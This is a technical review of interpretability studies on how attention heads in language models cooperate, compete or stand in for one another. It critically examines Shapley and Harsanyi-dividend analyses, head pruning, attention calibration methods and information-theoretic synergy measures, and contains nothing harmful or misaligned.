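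The clusters could also come from BLiMP's templates, which use a fixed vocabulary and often make constructions in the same category look alike. Fekete and Bjerva think this is unlikely to matter because the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are equally formulaic. That makes each judgement fair, but two constructions could still have similar profiles because their templates are similar.

### Does pruning for one construction harm its neighbours?

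Fekete and Bjerva tested the clusters by removing heads. For each construction, they pruned the ten heads with the highest Shapley values, about 7 per cent of the total, and measured how much accuracy fell on every construction. If a cluster reflects a subnetwork, accuracy should fall more on constructions in the same cluster than on those outside it.

They report this test for the six BERT clusters that have counterparts in RoBERTa. In the table, t is the average accuracy change inside minus the average change outside, relative to the uncertainty in that difference. A negative t means more damage inside.

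| Cluster | What it mainly tests | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | which noun "himself" or "her" can refer to | −8.7 | < 0.001 |
| Filler-gap | question words moved to the front | −4.9 | < 0.001 |
| NPI | where words like "ever" can occur | −4.8 | < 0.001 |
| Quantifiers | phrases such as "at most" | −2.1 | 0.11 |
| Wh vs "that" | the choice between words like "who" and "that" | −1.9 | 0.16 |
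| Island effects | phrases that a question word can't move out of | +1.0 | 0.33 |

Three of the six differences are significant. When Fekete and Bjerva tried 125 random clusters, only two (1.6 per cent) gave a significant difference. If each of the six had the same chance, three or more would be significant about once in 13,000 tries. This comparison is more convincing than the p-values, because a t-test treats all the results as independent even though many come from pruning the same ten heads.

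The two clusters with p-values of 0.11 and 0.16 contain only two constructions each, too few for a useful test. The island cluster failed more clearly, because pruning did slightly less damage inside it than outside. Fekete and Bjerva suggest the model may spread this knowledge over more than ten heads, or the cluster may be incomplete, since it has only five of the eight island constructions. They also acknowledge that zeroing heads can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to what the heads do.

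The test slightly favours the clusters. Fekete and Bjerva count four results inside a cluster of two constructions, which is possible only if they also tested each construction with its own ten heads removed. Removing those heads should harm that construction most, whether or not the other construction relies on them. These same-construction tests make up half the results in a cluster of two and a seventh in a cluster of seven. The random clusters presumably have the same advantage, so it can't explain why so few of them passed.

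A more basic limitation is that the clusters and the pruning test are closely related. Constructions are clustered together because similar heads had high values for them, so removing those heads should harm them all. A positive result confirms that Shapley values estimated from partly switched-off networks can predict the damage from removing ten heads together. But it doesn't show that the clusters correspond to linguistic categories, because that depends on which constructions each cluster contains. RoBERTa's agreement cluster, one of the best matches to theory, has no reported pruning result.

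### Shared heads are not necessarily cooperating heads

Even a perfect cluster would not show that its heads work together. Two invented constructions, X and Y, both rely on heads A and B:

| Heads on | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 0 |
| B only | 10 | 0 |
| both | 10 | 10 |

Each head has a Shapley value of 5 for both constructions, so X and Y have identical profiles and k-means would always put them in the same cluster. But the pair's interaction index is −10 for X, where either head is enough, and +10 for Y, which requires both.

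Pruning the top heads as a group would not distinguish X from Y, since removing both A and B lowers performance by 10 points on either task. Removing A alone would leave performance on X unchanged but lower it by 10 points on Y. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) compares tasks by this kind of single-head ablation and treats similar results as a sign of shared circuitry. That method would separate X from Y but, like any leave-one-out test, would miss X's reliance on the two heads.

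When Fekete and Bjerva removed more and more heads, starting with the most valuable, average accuracy fell in a nearly straight line. If the heads were independent, each removal should lower accuracy by less than the one before, unless the heads' values were about equal. The steady fall could be a sign of redundancy, with some heads compensating for others until several are gone. But accuracy is averaged over all the constructions, which could hide redundancy in some and synergy in others.

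In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that heads can stand in for one another. They gave every head in four Llama 3 models an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They then fitted all the gates together to improve the model's predictions on a task, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head that stays on despite the push towards 0 is helping, and one that stays off despite the push towards 1 is interfering.

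Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting ten times with different random seeds. On a set of syntax tasks, between 0.7 and 1.5 per cent of heads helped in every run, depending on the model, but 68 to 73 per cent helped in at least one. In mathematics, 18 to 38 per cent helped in every run. Many different sets of heads can apparently perform the syntax tasks, and whether a particular head matters depends on which others are on. The gates are not Shapley values and the syntax tasks are not BLiMP's, but the results are a reason to be careful about calling any ten heads "the" subnetwork for a construction.

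### Grammar in newer models

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested the same 67 constructions in seven newer models, with up to 7.2 billion parameters. They looked at individual numbers in the residual stream instead of heads. For each construction, they selected the 1 per cent whose size differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They did not need to train a classifier, because these models already assign a probability to each sentence.

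Their selections were much more stable than BERT's clusters. When they split the sentences for a construction in half and selected units using each half, the two sets of units overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent. Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma.

Agreement stood out as a category. Pairs of determiner-noun constructions shared 69 per cent of their units on average, and pairs of subject-verb constructions shared 40 per cent. Different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of their units, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for agreement and other constructions. This is consistent with the agreement cluster in RoBERTa. But most other categories showed little or no such pattern, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that models use largely separate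 units even for constructions that are grouped together in linguistic theory. They did not switch off one construction's units and test the others, as Fekete and Bjerva did with heads, so the overlap does not show that the shared units matter to both constructions.

Evidence from a different method supports the filler-gap cluster. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) changes a model's internal processing on one construction and measures how far the mechanism carries over to others. Agreement between categories found this way and Shapley clusters is better evidence than either alone, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

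### Specialised heads beyond grammar

Few studies compare heads' Shapley values across tasks. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close, reporting values for ten coding tasks, such as closing brackets and completing string literals. Only a few heads have values far from zero on each task. However, the values explain the predictions of a separate classifier, not the language model's performance.

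Studies with other scores suggest that how much the important heads overlap between tasks depends on the tasks and on the kind of attention. In *ALPS* (2025), general and coding tasks shared many of their most important heads, while mathematics had a more distinct set. *MWOP* (2026) used gradients to rank the 784 heads of a model that processes images and text. For attention from text to text, the ranking for reasoning correlated at only 0.55 to 0.60 with those for other tasks. For attention within the image, all the correlations between tasks were at least 0.88.

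In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues ran a test much like Fekete and Bjerva's on eight tasks that involve finding facts in company filings. They removed the heads that mattered most for one task and measured accuracy on all eight. In each of three models, accuracy fell broadly across the tasks, which suggests that the tasks rely on a shared pool of heads.

The strongest case for specialisation comes from broader abilities than grammar. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switched off random sets of heads and used the results to fit an additive score for each head. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Removing the five most important for mathematics lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 41 points but general performance by only 1 point. Removing the same five also lowered accuracy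 on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points.

The contrast arises partly because Bair and colleagues first excluded "universal" heads, which affect many tasks. Removing one of these, in the model's second layer, lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in coding and 38 on general tests. The longer lists of specialised heads are also unreliable. With 100 evaluations, the method found on average only a third of the five heads with the largest leave-one-out effects.

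Two heads account for most of the damage in mathematics, about 35 points. Earlier research found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Since addition needs both numbers, these heads probably depend on each other, but Bair and colleagues' score treats interactions between heads as noise.

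## Do heads in the same layer cooperate or compete?

The heads in one layer run in parallel, so none of them takes another's output as input. Any synergy or redundancy between them arises when later parts of the network or the final scoring respond to the sum of their outputs.

Some heads in the same layer cooperate by adding their outputs together. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces how Haiku, an Anthropic language model, tracks the number of characters in a line of text. Five heads in the first layer each write roughly along a straight line, but the sum of their outputs forms a curve that follows the count. Together the five predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

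Other heads have opposing effects. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) examines how models handle text that contradicts a fact they have learned. In one layer, two heads push strongly towards the false statement in the text, while another pushes towards the fact. That head and one in the next layer supply about 70 per cent of the total push towards the fact. Opposing heads compete in the everyday sense, but the game-theoretic interaction between two of them could still be zero if neither changes the other's effect on the score.

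### Eight players in each layer

*Cooperative or Competitive?* (Qu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures Harsanyi dividends among the heads of a layer in Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. In these models, several heads share one key/value head, which supplies the information used to match tokens and the content to copy. The paper treats each set of heads that share a key/value head as one player, which gives eight players per layer. Each player in Llama 3.1 8B is a group of four heads. This method can't detect interactions between heads in the same group.

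Qu and colleagues analyse one layer at a time and leave the others intact. The players in each layer are eight groups of heads, which form only 256 coalitions, so sampling is unnecessary. Testing all 32 layers of Llama this way requires 8,192 partly switched-off versions of the model. Treating the 256 groups across all layers as players in a single game would require about 10⁷⁷.

To switch off a head, they multiply its attention scores by 0.00001 before the model converts them to weights. The head then attends almost equally to every token and writes an average of what it could have copied. The value function for classification and multiple-choice tasks is the log-odds of the right answer:

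$$v=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The score is 0 when p is 50 per cent, 2.2 at 90 per cent and 4.6 at 99 per cent. Qu and colleagues found that accuracy and raw logits distinguished the coalitions poorly.

Qu and colleagues sorted the dividends in each layer from highest to lowest. A few coalitions had large positive dividends, most had dividends close to zero, and some had negative ones. They interpret positive dividends as cooperation and negative ones as competition, and conclude that most heads do not contribute cooperatively.

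That conclusion does not follow from the number of dividends near zero. Of the 255 non-empty coalitions, 8 are single groups, 28 are pairs and 219 have three or more members. If the groups interacted only in pairs, all 219 larger coalitions would have a dividend of zero, so the distribution would look sparse even if every pair cooperated strongly.

The sign of a dividend is also hard to interpret for more than two players. Suppose that three groups are perfect backups for one another, so that the score is 6 whenever at least one is on and 0 otherwise. Each group has a dividend of 6 and each pair has −6. The dividend of all three is 6 − 18 + 18 − 0, or +6. By Qu and colleagues' reading, these three groups cooperate, although any two of them could be turned off without changing the score. With eight perfect backups, coalitions of odd size would have positive dividends and those of even size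 negative ones, giving 128 positive dividends and 127 negative ones.

Qu and colleagues also draw on theory about which dividends matter. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) applies Harsanyi dividends to deep networks, with input variables such as the words of a sentence as the players. Follow-up work proved that a few large dividends can closely approximate the network's output on every masked version of an input. Qu and colleagues apply this theorem to attention heads because the dividends of heads and of input variables look similarly distributed. It follows from algebra that all the dividends together recover every coalition's score exactly, whatever the players are. But the approximation with a few large dividends needs separate evidence for heads, such as a test of how well those dividends alone predict the 256 scores in a layer.

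### Smoothing the heads outside the best group

Qu and colleagues then tried to improve the models by keeping the heads that cooperate and adjusting the rest. Their method, Game-theoretic Attention Calibration (GAC), changes how heads distribute their attention but leaves the model's weights alone:

1. For each layer, measure all 256 coalitions on a validation set with 300 examples from each dataset, and calculate the dividends.
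2. Find the coalition with the largest dividend, called the salient group, and leave its heads unchanged.
3. In every other head, find tokens that receive an average attention weight above 0.1. Skip the first token of the text, because models depend on the large amount of attention it usually gets.
4. Reduce the attention to those tokens to a tenth of its original value.
5. Share out the freed attention among the remaining tokens in proportion to the attention they already have, so that the weights still sum to 1.

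Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the first token, 0.30 to a comma, and 0.06 and 0.04 to two words. If the comma's share falls to 0.03, the formula raises the first token's share to 0.83 and the two words' shares to about 0.08 and 0.06. Most of the freed 0.27 goes to the first token because it already had the largest share.

Steps 3 to 5 come from an earlier method, ACT. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ACT to reduce attention to uninformative tokens such as full stops and line breaks. ACT tests each head separately and calibrates those where calibration improves accuracy. GAC instead chooses heads by the dividends of coalitions.

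The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on eight classification tasks:

| Task | No calibration | ACT | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment, two classes) | 92.1 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| SST5 (sentiment, five classes) | 48.3 | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| MR (film reviews) | 91.7 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 68.7 | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 73.2 | 74.1 | 88.3 |
| TREC (types of question) | 11.6 | 14.4 | 43.8 |
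| CB (whether a text supports a claim) | 64.3 | 67.9 | 82.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 82.0 | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| Average | 66.49 | 68.30 | 77.02 |

The average rises by 10.5 points for Llama, and by 9.4, 7.9 and 5.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B. The gains on six multiple-choice benchmarks are much smaller, between 1.7 and 2.9 points. GAC also improves a model that answers questions about images, by 0.7 to 2.5 points on tests of whether an object is in the picture.

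TREC accounts for 38 per cent of Llama's total gain in classification. The task has six categories, so random guessing would score about 17 per cent. The uncalibrated model scored only 11.6 per cent, which suggests a problem with the labels or the answer format, not just with understanding the questions. Yu and colleagues found almost the same score, 11.8 per cent, for the older Llama 2 7B, and it rose to 29.6 per cent when the prompt included five solved examples. Qwen2.5 7B's largest gain is similar. Its accuracy on SUBJ, which has two labels, rose from 49.6 per cent, about chance, to 81.2 per cent. Calibration may therefore help most by correcting a bias towards certain labels, which is useful but narrower than improving cooperation throughout the model.

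The gain on CB is large, but the estimate is imprecise. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/56, which implies a test set of only 56 examples. Llama answered ten more of them correctly after calibration.

### Does the choice of heads matter?

Qu and colleagues used two comparisons on multiple-choice tasks to test how they choose the salient group. When they calibrated every head and kept no group intact, accuracy fell below that of the original model. Keeping only the heads shared by as many positive-dividend coalitions as possible worked less well than keeping the coalition with the largest dividend.

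The first comparison shows that some heads should be left alone, but not that dividends are a good way to choose them. Keeping a random group of heads in each layer might also prevent the damage, and neither the main experiments nor the appendix tests this. The appendix compares ways of switching heads off, ways of redistributing the freed attention, and other methods for the image model.

A random group of heads would be a demanding control, because calibrating even one head often improves accuracy. When Yu and colleagues calibrated one head at a time in Llama 2 7B, accuracy on a broad knowledge test improved in more than 76.8 per cent of cases, and the worst choice lowered it by only 0.39 points. When they calibrated only 40 per cent of the heads that ACT had selected, average accuracy on four tasks rose from 71.6 to 73.3 per cent. Calibrating the full selection raised it to 73.8 per cent,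 so the smaller group produced about three quarters of the gain.

GAC's lead over ACT is some evidence for choosing heads by their interactions. In classification, the lead is 8.7 points for Llama. For Qwen2.5 7B, the published averages give a lead of only 1.1 points, but ACT's average of 77.23 appears to be a misprint. Its eight scores average 72.23, which would make the lead 6.1 points. However, the methods also differ in how they detect and reduce excess attention. ACT flags a token when it gets five times the average attention and by default reduces excess attention to 40 per cent of its original value, while GAC uses a fixed threshold and reduces it to 10 per cent. Testing a version of GAC that differs from ACT only in its choice of heads would show how much of the lead comes from that choice.

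### Does calibration increase cooperation?

Qu and colleagues argue that GAC promotes cooperation because it greatly increases the sum of a layer's dividends. They report totals for 32 layers, the number in Llama 3.1 8B. The totals were all negative before calibration, from −4.71 to −0.65, and all positive afterwards, from 42.93 to 425.78.

But the sum of the dividends is a poor measure of cooperation. By efficiency, which the paper's appendix lists among the axioms, it is just the full score minus the empty one, whatever the other coalitions score. Three invented pairs of groups, each scoring 0 when both are off, illustrate the problem:

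| How the groups relate | A only | B only | Both | Dividend of the pair | Sum of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Backups | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The sum is 4 in every row, whether the groups are synergistic, redundant or independent. If calibration doubled all the scores for the independent groups, the sum would rise to 8 but the pair's dividend would still be 0. So a larger sum may mean only that the calibrated model is more confident in the right answer, which its higher accuracy already suggests.

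The reported totals are also hard to reconcile with the definition of the score. The first layer's total after calibration is 371.50, and a log-odds difference of that size would multiply the odds of the right answer by about 10¹⁶¹. The figure labels its values "relative" dividend scores, a term the paper does not define, and its colour scale runs from −1 to 1. If no coalition could score above 1, the total could not exceed 255, but it does in 17 of the 32 layers. So either the totals and colours use different scales, or the colours stop changing at 1.

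If Qu and colleagues divided every dividend in a layer by the same positive number, the total would still be proportional to the difference between the full and empty scores. This could explain the size of the totals but not their signs before calibration. Negative totals in all 32 layers would mean that the model answers better when all the attention in any one layer is almost uniform, which would be surprising for a model that gets two thirds of its classifications right. If they instead scaled each coalition's dividend differently, efficiency no longer holds, and it is unclear what the sum measures.

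Counting the empty coalition, as in the appendix's version of the axiom, does not resolve the discrepancy. The total would then be the full model's score, which is the same whichever layer's groups are the players, so the totals for all layers should be equal.

Qu and colleagues also report that most individual dividends become positive. This would be stronger evidence than the total, because if all dividends for two or more groups were positive, each group would add more when others were present. But it depends on the same undefined scores.

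A more direct test would sum only the dividends of coalitions with at least two members. Efficiency makes this simple, because the sum equals

$$v(N)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i}\bigl[v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

For eight groups, this takes only ten of the 256 scores that Qu and colleagues already measured. In the table, it gives 0 for independent groups, −4 for backups and 4 for groups that are both needed. Dividing it by the full score minus the empty one would also remove any change caused only by scaling all the scores by the same factor.

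### The same heads can be redundant and dependent

Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, studied a model with one layer of 16 attention heads and no neurons. The model reads a shuffled string of 0s, 1s and 2s and has to decide whether there are more 1s than 0s. Because it has only 16 heads, they could score all 65,536 coalitions of heads, and they scored each one in several ways.

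One way to score a set of heads is to make all other heads output zero and measure the accuracy of the model's own answers. Every head but one scores 50 per cent alone, which is no better than guessing. Only two pairs exceed 80 per cent, and the model does well only when most of its heads are active.

Another score does not depend on how the model uses its heads. Zsámboki and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the outputs of each coalition to test whether the answer could be recovered from them. Around half of the heads exceeded 98 per cent accuracy alone, while about 40 per cent were close to chance. Groups of three or four heads were nearly perfect.

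The two scores give some interactions opposite signs. Under the new classifier, two of the successful heads have a dividend between −50 and −46 percentage points, because each is almost perfect alone and guessing gives 50 per cent. Under the model's own answers, a pair that scores above 80 per cent together, when each head scores 50 alone, has a dividend above +30 points.

The difference arises because many heads push the model towards a fixed answer whatever the input. A head's output may contain the right count, but when the head runs alone, its bias hides the count. When all 16 heads run together, the biases balance. Zsámboki and colleagues found that the biases also help the model end the text after giving the answer, which is another part of the task. The heads therefore carry redundant information but depend on one another to produce a usable output.

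The researchers also found why some heads fail. A successful head attends about equally to 0s and 1s and gives the 2s less than a tenth as much attention. When they removed attention to the 2s and kept attention to the 0s and 1s within a factor of ten of each other, every head became nearly perfect under the new classifier.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a small model whose second-layer heads all seemed to do the same job, each giving on average about 0.8 of its attention to the correct token. On individual inputs, their attention often differed, and their effects on performance were not additive. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that the heads work in combination, whereas earlier research found that similar heads had additive effects.

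### Entropies of attention patterns

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) calculates dividends without ablation, by comparing the heads' attention in the intact model. The study covers the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT and all 22 layers of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. It reports that every group of three heads has a negative dividend and concludes that heads are redundant in a way that pairs alone do not reveal.

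The data are 500 school mathematics problems. For each problem, Bouchaffra records which token each head attends to most at every position, which gives a sequence of positions called a pattern. The value of a coalition is the entropy of its heads' patterns, H, which is higher when the patterns are more varied. The dividend of a pair is the mutual information of the two heads, which measures how far the pattern of one predicts that of the other:

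$$I(i;j)=H_i+H_j-H_{ij}$$

The reported values suggest a serious problem with the sample size. The 500 examples differ in wording and length, so a head may produce a different pattern for each one. Its entropy is then ln 500, or 6.215, the highest value that 500 examples allow. The joint entropy of two such heads is also 6.215, since combining them cannot produce more than 500 patterns. Their mutual information is therefore 6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215.

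Bouchaffra reports exactly this value for nearly all pairs of heads in BERT. Unrelated heads would give the same result. If each head were replaced with a list of 500 different random numbers, one for each problem, every pair would still get 6.215, because each number would identify its problem and so "predict" the other heads' numbers for that problem. The paper attributes small departures from 6.215, such as 6.204, to sampling noise. The formula gives 6.204 if one head repeats a pattern within each of four pairs of problems and all its other patterns are unique.

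The GPT-2 values fit the same explanation. Pair dividends range from about 5.4 to 6.2, and the paper notes that head 1 has a lower entropy than the others. If that entropy is 5.403 and heads 0 and 2 have unique patterns, every pair and the trio have a joint entropy of 6.215. The dividends are then

$$I(0;1)=6.215+5.403-6.215=5.403$$

$$\Delta(0,1,2)=-\bigl[(6.215+5.403+6.215)-3(6.215)+6.215\bigr]=-5.403$$

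The trio's reported value is −5.403. A single head with some repeated patterns can therefore explain both the lowest pair values and the supposed higher-order redundancy.

This method made a positive dividend almost impossible. If one head in a trio has a unique pattern for every problem, the formula reduces to minus the mutual information of the other two heads. Mutual information can't be negative, so the dividend can't be positive. The finding that every trio is redundant may therefore reflect only the small number of examples and the large variety of patterns.

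The signs are also inconsistent. The paper states that a coalition's energy equals its entropy and that dividends come from the usual alternating sum. For a pair, that sum is the joint entropy minus the two separate entropies, which equals the negative of the mutual information, but the paper gives the pair formula with the opposite sign. For the trio in GPT-2, the stated method would give +5.403 instead of the reported −5.403. An appendix adds a minus sign that makes the reported pair and trio values consistent with each other, but this amounts to using the negative of the entropy as the energy. Reversing every sign would make the pairs negative and the trio positive, as in the example of perfect backups.

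Better estimates would require many more examples or a much simpler description of attention, such as whether a head attends mainly to the previous token. Even then, the estimates would not measure task performance.

### Pruning heads with repetitive attention

Bouchaffra also used the dividends to prune GPT-2, and this experiment has to be judged separately because it measures performance directly. Each head's importance is its own entropy plus half of its mutual information with each of the other heads in its layer. The lowest-scoring heads in each layer are removed first. Perplexity on the mathematics problems changed as follows:

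| Heads removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| none | 28.4 |
| 5% | 30.1 |
| 10% | 31.6 |
| 20% | 33.4 |
| 20% at random | about 38.0 |

Pruning a fifth of the heads by score increased perplexity about half as much as random pruning did. Random pruning sometimes did better when the share of heads removed was about 12 per cent or less. The paper does not compare the scores with leave-one-out effects or the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the scores improve on simpler methods.

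The flaw in the dividends suggests a simpler explanation of the scores. If the other 11 heads in a layer never repeat a pattern, a head's mutual information with each of them equals its own entropy. Its importance is then 6.5 times its entropy, so the ranking depends only on how often the head repeats its own patterns. The result is some evidence that heads with repetitive attention are easier to remove from GPT-2, but explaining it does not require any interaction between heads.

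These scores are also far from Shapley values. If all 12 heads in a layer have unique patterns, the layer's entropy is 6.215 and each head's exact Shapley value is a twelfth of that, or 0.52. The approximation gives every head 40.4. The values differ partly because the approximation ignores larger coalitions and partly because it uses opposite signs for the entropies of single heads and pairs.

The reported saving in computation also seems too high. Bouchaffra reports that removing 20 per cent of the heads reduced arithmetic operations by 18 per cent and raised speed by 22 per cent. In GPT-2, the neurons in a layer require about twice as much computation as the heads when texts are short. Removing a fifth of the heads should therefore save only about 7 per cent of the layer's operations, so the 18 per cent figure may cover attention alone.

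### Synergy in the activity of heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) found substantial synergy between heads, which might appear to conflict with Bouchaffra's result. They also used information theory, but they recorded the size of each head's output while a model generated 100 tokens. For every pair of heads, in the same layer or different ones, they estimated how much information about the heads' next activity was available from either head alone (redundancy) and how much was available only from both together (synergy).

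Heads in the middle layers had mostly synergistic relationships, and heads in the early and late layers had mostly redundant ones. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In Pythia 1B, it was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it. The redundancy in early layers agrees with Bouchaffra's conclusion about GPT-2 and BERT, but this is weak evidence because Bouchaffra's method would probably have found redundancy in any layer.

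Unlike Bouchaffra's scores, these do not depend on whether a whole attention pattern repeats. But they use the size of a head's output, which does not show its direction. Two heads whose outputs grow and shrink together would therefore seem redundant even if one made the right answer more likely and the other made it less likely.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the scores by disrupting heads. Switching off the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than switching off heads in random order. On a mathematics benchmark, adding noise to the most synergistic 25 per cent of heads lowered accuracy more than adding noise to random heads, and adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered it least. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this result as evidence that complex tasks depend more on synergistic heads.

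However, the comparison does not separate synergy from depth. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers and the redundant ones near the first and last layers, so the middle layers might just matter more for mathematics. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within each layer would control for depth. Depth could also explain the results of their training experiment, in which they updated only half of a model's heads. Training the more synergistic half improved math accuracy more than training the redundant half or a random half when they used reinforcement learning, but the choice made no significant difference when they used supervised training on worked solutions.

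Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, use a measure designed for heads in the same layer. For each pair of heads, they multiply the similarity of the weights with which the heads write to the residual stream by the similarity of the error signals the heads receive in training. The product is high when two heads write in similar directions and training pushes them the same way. They treat a high total across pairs as a sign that heads duplicate one another's information and errors.

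They then trained Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small language model, with added penalties for redundancy between heads. On six tests for false or unsupported answers, its scores were on average 8 per cent higher than with ordinary training. The largest gain was from 0.376 to 0.445, on questions that require recognising false answers. Average performance on knowledge tests hardly changed. This supports reducing redundancy during training, at least in a model of this size.

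The product can miss cooperation, because two heads that write in completely different directions score zero even if later layers need both outputs to produce an answer. In the table of invented pairs, heads that are both needed could have the same score as independent ones. Chakrabarti and Balachundar also report that the training strengthened the coupling within certain groups of heads and left pairs outside those groups almost unchanged on average. They call the groups coalitions, but they identified them by clustering the similarity scores and did not measure what the heads in a group achieve together.

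## How do heads interact across layers?

Unlike heads in the same layer, heads in different layers can form chains, in which a later head reads what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. To detect chains, researchers have to include heads from several layers in one game, so the number of coalitions grows quickly. One recent study samples coalitions of 96 heads and fits a statistical model to their scores. Another tests all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads whose roles earlier researchers had worked out.

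### Three layers at a time

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analysed three groups of layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The groups are layers 1 to 3, 14 to 16 and 30 to 32. Each group has its own game, in which the players are the group's 96 heads and the other 29 layers stay intact. The value function is accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

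The data for each group came from 5,000 runs of the model. In each run, a random set of the group's heads stayed active and the output of the others was set to zero. A run took about 1.7 seconds, so one group took about two and a half hours on a single graphics card.

Since 96 heads form about 8 × 10²⁸ coalitions, Butler and colleagues measured the scores of only some of them and fitted gradient-boosted trees to predict the rest. A decision tree predicts a score by applying a series of tests, such as whether a certain head is on. Boosting adds many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Trees can represent interactions because later tests in a tree depend on the results of earlier ones.

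Trees work best when interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large interaction among several units comes with large effects for smaller subsets of them. Butler and colleagues found this pattern among words and image patches, but did not measure it among heads. In their simulations, trees did poorly on interactions without this hierarchy, so the method could miss heads that matter only as a group.

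### From trees to interaction indices

The fitted trees convert exactly into Fourier coefficients, a list of numbers F(T), one for each set of heads T, that together give the predicted score of any coalition:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

To calculate F(T), take the average score of coalitions that contain an even number of T's members, subtract the average for those that contain an odd number, and halve the result. In the three-head example, the average score is 4 without A and 8 with A, so A's coefficient is −2. The full list is:

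| Set | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| none | 6 |
| A | −2 |
| B | −2 |
| C | −1.5 |
| A, B | −2 |
| A, C | 0.5 |
| B, C | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | 0.5 |

A head's Banzhaf value is −2 times its coefficient, which gives 4, 4 and 3 as before. The Banzhaf interaction index of a pair, a plain average of its joint effect over all coalitions of the others, is 4 times the pair's coefficient. For A and B that is −8. (The paper's conversion table gives −2 times the coefficient for sets of any size, which appears to be a misprint.) The Shapley versions also draw on larger sets:

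$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T|\ \text{odd}}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|},\qquad I_{ij}=4\sum_{\substack{T\supseteq\{i,j\}\\ |T|\ \text{even}}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|-1}$$

For A, this gives −2 × (−2 + 0.5/3), or 3.67. For the pair AB, it gives −8, because no larger set has an even number of members.

One fitted model is therefore enough to compute any of these indices without running the network again. But sampling coalitions uniformly at random suits the Banzhaf versions better, because it almost never draws the very small and very large coalitions that the Shapley versions also depend on.

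### Interactions by depth

Butler and colleagues summarised the coefficients as energy, the sum of their squares. The total energy, excluding the empty set, equals the variance of the score across random coalitions. In the three-head example, this total is 15, with 68 per cent from single heads and 32 per cent from interactions.

The poster that Butler and colleagues presented with the paper gives the energy shares for Llama:

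| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The share for interactions rises from a fifth to almost half. The entire increase comes from interactions within layers, although only a third of the possible pairs in each group (1,488 of 4,560) are within a layer. If pairs account for most of the interaction energy, the average pair within a layer has about 1.4 times the energy of the average pair across layers in the first group and about 8 times in the last.

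Heads within a group are at most two layers apart, so the study would miss any chain of dependence between heads in, say, layers 3 and 15. The flat share across layers therefore does not show that heads in different layers rarely depend on one another.

Energy also has no sign, so it does not show whether the interactions are synergistic or redundant. Redundancy would fit Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that activity among heads in late layers is mostly redundant. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) studies models including Llama 3.1 8B and reports that the vectors a head uses to match and copy tokens can often be reproduced by a weighted sum of the corresponding vectors from two to five other heads, usually in the same layer. Heads that compute similar things might be able to replace one another, although similar vectors do not prove that.

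The ablation could create artificial interactions within layers, because Butler and colleagues scaled up the output of the remaining heads to compensate for the missing ones. With half of a layer's heads off, the output of the rest doubled. Suppose a layer has two independent heads that each add 3 to the score. Either one alone, doubled, adds 6, as much as the two together, so they look like perfect backups. With 32 heads the distortion is much smaller. If the score were a linear function of a layer's output, scaling would account for only about 3 per cent of the energy, and the share would be similar at every depth. Scaling is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, unless later parts of the network amplify the distortion.

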